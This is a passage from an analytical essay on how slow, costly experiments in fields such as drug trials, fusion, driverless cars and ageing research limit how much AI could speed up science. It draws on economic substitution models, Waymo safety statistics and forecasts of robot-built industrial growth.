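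The Phase II success rate will show how much this matters. If AI systems trained on data from cells, animals and old trials raise it far above the usual 29%, they will have avoided much of Teslo's loop. If it stays near 29% until companies run many more early trials, AI systems will be learning how drugs affect people only as fast as doctors can test them.

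## Which fields are held back most, and by how much

A computer can check a formal proof in seconds, while testing whether a treatment makes people live longer may take decades. Most research falls in between. How fast a field progresses also depends on how many experiments it can run at once.

### Eleven fields compared

In the table, a round lasts until researchers have learned enough to decide what to do next. In particle physics, a round can include building a whole collider. The figures for training AI models and printing chips come from *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025). For driverless cars, a round is the time that Waymo, an American robotaxi company, needs to drive 275 million miles, a distance the RAND Corporation calculated in 2016.

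| Field | Length of a round | Cost | Can experiments run in parallel? | What sets the floor | Source of figures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Seconds to check a formal proof | Almost nothing | Yes | Compute | Bisht and colleagues |
| Software | Seconds for a code test, about 3 months to train a leading AI model | Almost nothing for a code test | Yes, until the chips run out | Compute | Davidson and colleagues |
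| Early drug discovery | Days or weeks for cells, months for animals | From 3 cents in ingredients for a protein test | Yes, hundreds on one plate | Growth of cells and animals | Amodei, OpenAI and Ginkgo |
| Materials | Hours to simulate a material, up to months to make it | Small per sample, but Periodic Labs raised $300 million | Yes | Making and measuring samples | Bisht and colleagues, Periodic Labs |
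| Chip design | Weeks to start printing a design, years to build a factory | $65 billion for three factories | Designs yes, factories only a few | Manufacturing and construction | Davidson and colleagues, TSMC |
| Rockets | 49 days after one Starship failure, 3 months on average | About $100 million per Starship | Partly | Factories and launch pads | SpaceX, outside estimates |
| Driverless cars | About 16 months for 275 million miles | Unpublished, and passengers pay part of it | Yes, across thousands of cars | Rarity of fatal crashes | RAND, Waymo |
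| Late clinical trials | 4 months for Pfizer's vaccine, nearly 7 years for pelacarsen | Median $48 million, up to $1 billion | Patients yes, phases mostly no | Pace of disease and number of outcomes | Pfizer, Novartis, Moore and colleagues, Teslo |
| Fusion | About 28 years from agreement to research at ITER | More than €20 billion | Very few large machines | Construction | ITER |
| Particle physics | 4 years for an upgrade, about 27 for a new collider | $1.5 billion, or $19 billion | Very few large machines | Construction and agreement | CERN, Zerlauth, Swissinfo |
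| Ageing | About 3 years in mice, decades in people | Roughly $50 million for one proposed trial | Yes, but nobody ages faster | Length of life | Organisers of the TAME trial |

Spescha (2026), in *Why Some Sciences Achieve More Rapid Progress*, argues that sciences of small, well-defined objects advance faster because their experiments are quick, cheap and easy to run in parallel. However, the size of the equipment and the speed of the process seem to matter more than the size of the object. Protein mixtures fit Spescha's argument, since each takes up one small well, but protons are far smaller and physicists need a 27-kilometre ring to study them.

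Chip designers can do most of their testing in software because engineers build chips to behave predictably, so they pay for physical tests only near the end. Davidson and colleagues estimate that making as many AI chips as already exist would take about another 12 months, so even a much better design would take a while to make much difference.

On an existing fusion machine, an experiment can be over in seconds, and AI can help researchers get more out of each one. In 2022 Google DeepMind and a Swiss laboratory showed that an AI controller trained in simulation could shape the hot gas inside a real reactor. But some questions need a bigger reactor, which can take decades to build. The members of ITER, an international project in France, signed their agreement in 2006, and in 2024 the project postponed the start of research to 2034.

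The minimum time an experiment takes is hardest to reduce in research on ageing. In the late 1980s two American groups began feeding monkeys less to see whether they would live longer. More than twenty years later, one group reported longer lives and the other reported no such effect. The two teams then compared their data and attributed the disagreement partly to differences in diet. Repeating the experiment with a better diet would again take as long as a monkey lives.

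The organisers of the proposed TAME trial hope to avoid such a wait by counting new age-related diseases instead of measuring lifespan. They want to give the diabetes drug metformin to about 3,000 people aged 65 to 79 and follow them for six years. Even if the drug delayed those diseases, the organisers would still not know how much longer people lived.

AI could help some of these fields far more than others. Better automation could have let Ginkgo run about 15 times as many rounds of experiments, and instant analysis and paperwork might let SpaceX fly twice as often after a failure. For the Future Circular Collider, instant analysis would save at most about 5% of the 42 years between the first design studies and the last planned collision.

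### Proving that a driverless car is safe

For every 100 million miles that Americans drove in 2013, about 1.09 people died. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of RAND asked how far driverless cars would have to go to show that they were no worse. The rule of three gives the answer:

miles without a death = 3 / (1.09 / 100 million) ≈ 275 million

A single car driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need more than 1,200 years. RAND's hypothetical fleet of 100 cars would need 12.5 years. Waymo's fleet is much larger and drives more than 4 million miles a week, so it would need about 16 months.

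Waymo reported in September 2026 that its cars had driven over 270 million miles without a human driver by the end of June. It must have passed RAND's distance soon afterwards, but RAND's calculation assumes no deaths. In at least two crashes in 2025, someone died after another vehicle ran into a Waymo car. If both deaths count, the required distance rises to about 580 million miles, which Waymo would reach around the end of 2027 at that pace if nobody else died.

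Leaving these deaths out for Waymo alone would be unfair, even though its software may have done nothing wrong, because the human death rate also includes people who died through no fault of their own driver.

The evidence is much clearer for less severe crashes. Waymo calculates that, up to March 2026, its cars had 47 fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. This was a 94% reduction, from about 50 expected crashes to about three. With so few crashes, the true reduction could be anywhere from about 82% to 99%, but even 82% would be a large improvement.

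In driverless-car testing, serious crashes are a surrogate endpoint for deaths. Because they are roughly twenty times as common as deaths, a company can learn from them in about a twentieth of the time. eWeek's *Waymo's Safety Stats Are So Good* describes a peer-reviewed study that had already found an 85% reduction in suspected serious injuries after 56 million miles.

The surrogate could still mislead. Quartz (2026) notes that Waymo's cars drive only on urban roads the company has already mapped, so their record is little evidence of how they would handle an icy mountain road. All the cars also run similar software, so a faulty update could make thousands of them repeat the same mistake on the same day, which is unlikely with human drivers. In principle, every major update makes the earlier miles weaker evidence about the new version.

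Narayanan and Kapoor are right that safety slowed self-driving cars for two decades. But once the cars were good enough, deployment grew quickly. According to eWeek, Waymo went from 10,000 rides a week in May 2023 to 250,000 in April 2025, doubling about every five months. Waymo could expand this quickly partly because passengers paid for rides that also tested the cars.

### When thinking runs ahead of experiments

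A slow field holds back the rest of the economy only if other fields need its results. Economists often use the following formula for inputs that depend on one another:

Y = (aK^ρ + (1 − a)E^ρ)^(1/ρ)

- Y is output, such as the pace of research.
- K is the amount of thinking.
- E is the number of experiments.
- a is the weight given to thinking, between 0 and 1.
- ρ (rho) measures how easily extra thinking can make up for a shortage of experiments.

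If thinking and experiments both equal 1 today, output is also 1. If ρ is 1, output is a weighted sum, and enough thinking can replace any number of experiments. If ρ is negative, K^ρ shrinks towards zero as thinking grows, so even unlimited thinking alone can't raise output above (1 − a)^(1/ρ). With a = 0.5, that ceiling is 0.5^(−1) = 2 when ρ is −1, and 0.5^(−5) = 32 when ρ is −0.2.

| ρ | Output with 100 times the thinking | With a million times the thinking | With unlimited thinking |
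|---|---|---|---|
| −2.3 | 1.35 | 1.35 | 1.35 |
| −1 | 1.98 | 2.0 | 2 |
| −0.4 | 3.9 | 5.6 | 5.7 |
| −0.2 | 6.0 | 24 | 32 |
| 0 | 10 | 1,000 | No ceiling |

At ρ = −1 the formula becomes Amdahl's law, with a as the share of time spent thinking. Anyone who sets ρ at −0.2 therefore believes that researchers can find ways around slow experiments, a possibility Amdahl's law doesn't allow for.

The value of a matters just as much. It is small in a field that already has far more ideas than it can test, because extra thinking adds little there. With ρ at −0.2, lowering a from 0.5 to 0.1 reduces the ceiling from 32 to 1.7. Late clinical trials are probably closer to a = 0.1 than to a = 0.5.

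Some economists avoid a ceiling on scientific progress through their choice of formula. In *AI in Science*, Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2026) calculate scientific productivity by multiplying the productivity of four stages, from asking a question to testing the answer. They warn that clinical trials could hold back the whole process, but in their formula a tenfold improvement in generating ideas makes science ten times as productive even if testing never improves.

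### How well anyone knows ρ

Nobody has measured ρ for thinking and physical experiments across science. The usual estimates of ρ describe how easily companies can replace workers with machines or buildings. Tom Davidson, in *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, gives their range as −1.2 to −0.15. With an even split, the ceiling could therefore be anywhere from about 2 to about 100.

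Davidson doubts that these estimates apply to AI research, where the experiments run on chips. Economists typically observe the ratio of workers to equipment changing by about a factor of two, while AI could multiply the amount of thinking by many thousands. Their data also cover companies hiring more people, but not people becoming much cleverer. And companies can reorganise over time. If a factory doubles its staff overnight, the workers get in each other's way, but after a few years the managers may have found work for all of them.

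He thinks ρ for AI research most likely lies between −0.2 and 0. He gives a 10 to 40% chance that AI software improves enough within a year to be worth 100,000 times as much training compute, without any new hardware. Part of his reasoning is that better software lets researchers run more experiments on the same chips. Biologists have no equivalent way to fit twice as many mouse lifetimes into a year, so his argument for a high ρ is weaker in biology.

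A commenter on his essay challenged the formula with the example of an AI company whose only researcher, Bob, thinks ten times more slowly than other people. If Bob applied the formula to his own company, he might conclude that billions of superintelligent colleagues could make progress only a few times faster. Yet real companies already work far faster than Bob could. Applying the formula therefore requires evidence about whether a field is currently limited by thinking or by experiments, and assuming an even split hides the lack of that evidence.

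Even for AI research, estimates conflict. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) first estimated that researchers and compute are strong substitutes, which implies that compute sets no ceiling on progress. When they allowed for the growing size of the experiments that leading companies need, they found almost no substitution. In that case, AI researchers would need more chips to make much faster progress. They plan controlled trials to find out which estimate is more accurate.

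### Jones and Tonetti's weak links

Jones and Tonetti (2026) study the whole American economy in *Past Automation and Future A.I.* They divide production into tasks that people or machines can do, and assume that the economy needs all of them. A weak link is a task that limits total output however much the others improve.

They set the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), to 0.3. Since σ equals 1 / (1 − ρ), this makes ρ about −2.3 and substitution very difficult. Their evidence includes a review of many earlier studies that puts the average at 0.3, although two more recent studies found values between 0.4 and 0.7.

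If the elasticity of substitution between tasks (σ) is 0.3, automating a few tasks raises output only a little. Software makes up about 2% of the economy, and infinitely productive software would raise output by less than 1%. Jones and Tonetti take the thinking that people now do at computers to be about a third of the economy. If AI did all of it infinitely well, output would rise by less than a fifth. Even if machines did 95% of all tasks infinitely well, output would rise only about 3.6-fold.

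A computer chip now has about 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s, but the share of American business income that goes to computers fell from about 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0% recently. Computing became so cheap that people spend a smaller share of their money on it and more on things that are still scarce.

In Jones and Tonetti's model, automation also speeds up research, which leads to more automation. But if automation continues at its historical pace, Americans in 2060 will be only 13% richer than on the present trend. The estimate was 19% in their January version and 15% in slides by Jones (2026), *A.I. and Our Economic Future*. In his faster scenario, all machines improve as quickly as computers have, and growth reaches 13% a year by 2040, compared with about 2% historically.

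The weakest part of Jones and Tonetti's evidence is the history of automation, which they got by asking ChatGPT which tasks machines had taken over and when. They call this measurement "heroic". In their main estimate, machines in American business improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people did. If ChatGPT's rate of automation is twice the true one, that minimum falls to 0.1 points.

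The weak links in their model also differ from slow experiments. Tasks in the model are slow because people still do them, so a good enough machine can take them over and do them faster. A robot nurse might recruit patients for a clinical trial faster than a human nurse, but the trial would still have to wait for the patients' arteries to clog.

Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026) challenges the forecast. The blogger expects robots to match human workers at general physical labour around the end of this decade, which would mean that people were no longer the weak links and that the value of σ mattered much less. He expects growth of at least 30% a year by 2040, though he thinks other limits, such as energy, would remain.

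### Moving effort to faster fields

People don't need progress in every field. Davidson points out that AI companies might reach superintelligence through small experiments, better data or better ways of using existing models, and only one of these has to work. Some practical goals also have more than one solution. If fusion research stays slow, engineers can build better solar panels and batteries, which they can test much sooner.

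Drug companies have already shifted effort in this way, favouring blood cancers over diseases with slower trials. This benefited investors and people with leukaemia, but a leukaemia drug doesn't help an elderly woman with weak bones. Moving effort to faster fields increases total progress, although people who need results from a slower field still have to wait.

### Robots that build laboratories and factories

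Money can buy parallel experiments only if someone can build the laboratories. Robots might eventually build them very quickly. If robots can make more robots and robot factories, each generation of robots can build a larger one. Some forecasters call this growth an industrial explosion.

The forecasters expect it to begin before robots can replace human workers. AI could watch factory staff through cameras and tell them how to do each job better, and office workers who had lost their jobs could move into physical work. The forecasters estimate that this could raise physical output about tenfold within a few years. The estimate seems optimistic, because it assumes ordinary companies could match the productivity of the best ones. Factories were slow to reorganise around electricity, and taking instructions from AI would also require reorganisation.

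Once robots can do all the work, the speed depends on how quickly equipment can produce more equipment. In 2022 American manufacturers produced about $2.6 trillion of value using $5.4 trillion of buildings and machines. If they made only buildings and machines, they could replace all of their own in about two years. The forecasters shorten this to about one year, because robots can work at night and AI might manage them better.

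If the number of robots doubled every year, it would grow a thousandfold in ten years. If the doubling time halved after every three doublings, as robots became cheaper to build, this would take about five and a half years. The forecasters think doubling times could eventually fall to days or weeks, since fruit fly populations can double in days, but nobody knows how to make fly-sized machines that can build a chip factory.

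Davidson and colleagues apply the same idea to AI chips. Improving AI software has the shortest delay, because training a new leading model takes about three months. New chip technology takes many months to reach large numbers of chips, and new factories take years. But they think factory-building is the most likely of the three to keep accelerating once AI and robots do all the work. They put the chance at about 80%, compared with about 50% for software, because twice as many robots can build roughly twice as many factories, while adding researchers may bring diminishing returns. Both figures exclude delays people could cause, such as regulation and war.

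Robots would help most in fields held back by construction. If they cut the construction of the Future Circular Collider from 19 years to five, the project would take 28 years instead of 42. Most of the other 23 years would go to reaching agreement and collecting data. In ageing research, a thousand times as many laboratories could test a thousand times as many drugs on mice, but researchers would still have to wait about three years for the first mice to die.

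### When more researchers don't help

The forecasts of explosive growth also assume that a huge number of AI researchers could find useful work. Trammell doubts that research divides so easily, and assumes that the tools for coordinating researchers limit how many can work usefully. In the formula, this is the most extreme case of a negative ρ, because researchers beyond the limit add nothing.

Whether progress explodes then depends on how quickly those tools improve. If they improve as fast as the supply of research effort grows, the usual forecasts hold. If they improve more slowly than that but faster than technology as a whole, progress still explodes, but later. If they improve no faster than technology as a whole, AI could permanently raise the growth rate without making it keep rising.

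Trammell still thinks automated research will probably cause a technological explosion, and suggests a way to test how soon. Researchers could give larger and larger teams of AI agents the same problem, such as training a small language model more efficiently, and see when extra agents stop helping. This would show how well thinking can run in parallel, but it would leave out the wait for physical results.

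The differences between fields support Amodei's expectation that extra intelligence will be worth much more in some kinds of work than in others. They don't show how fast a whole economy could grow, because that depends heavily on ρ.

Researchers could make a first measurement of ρ in a self-driving laboratory by keeping the robots and the number of experiments the same and varying only how much compute the AI uses to plan each experiment. The effect of a small increase in compute would give a, which measures how much thinking matters at present, and the effect of a hundredfold increase would then give ρ. If a were 0.5 and the hundredfold increase made the laboratory improve its recipes six times as fast, ρ would be about −0.2, which would be good evidence for Yudkowsky and Soares's view that thought can replace many experiments. If, with the same a, the laboratory improved them only twice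 as fast, ρ would be about −1, and Narayanan and Kapoor would be right to expect experiments to limit the rate of progress.
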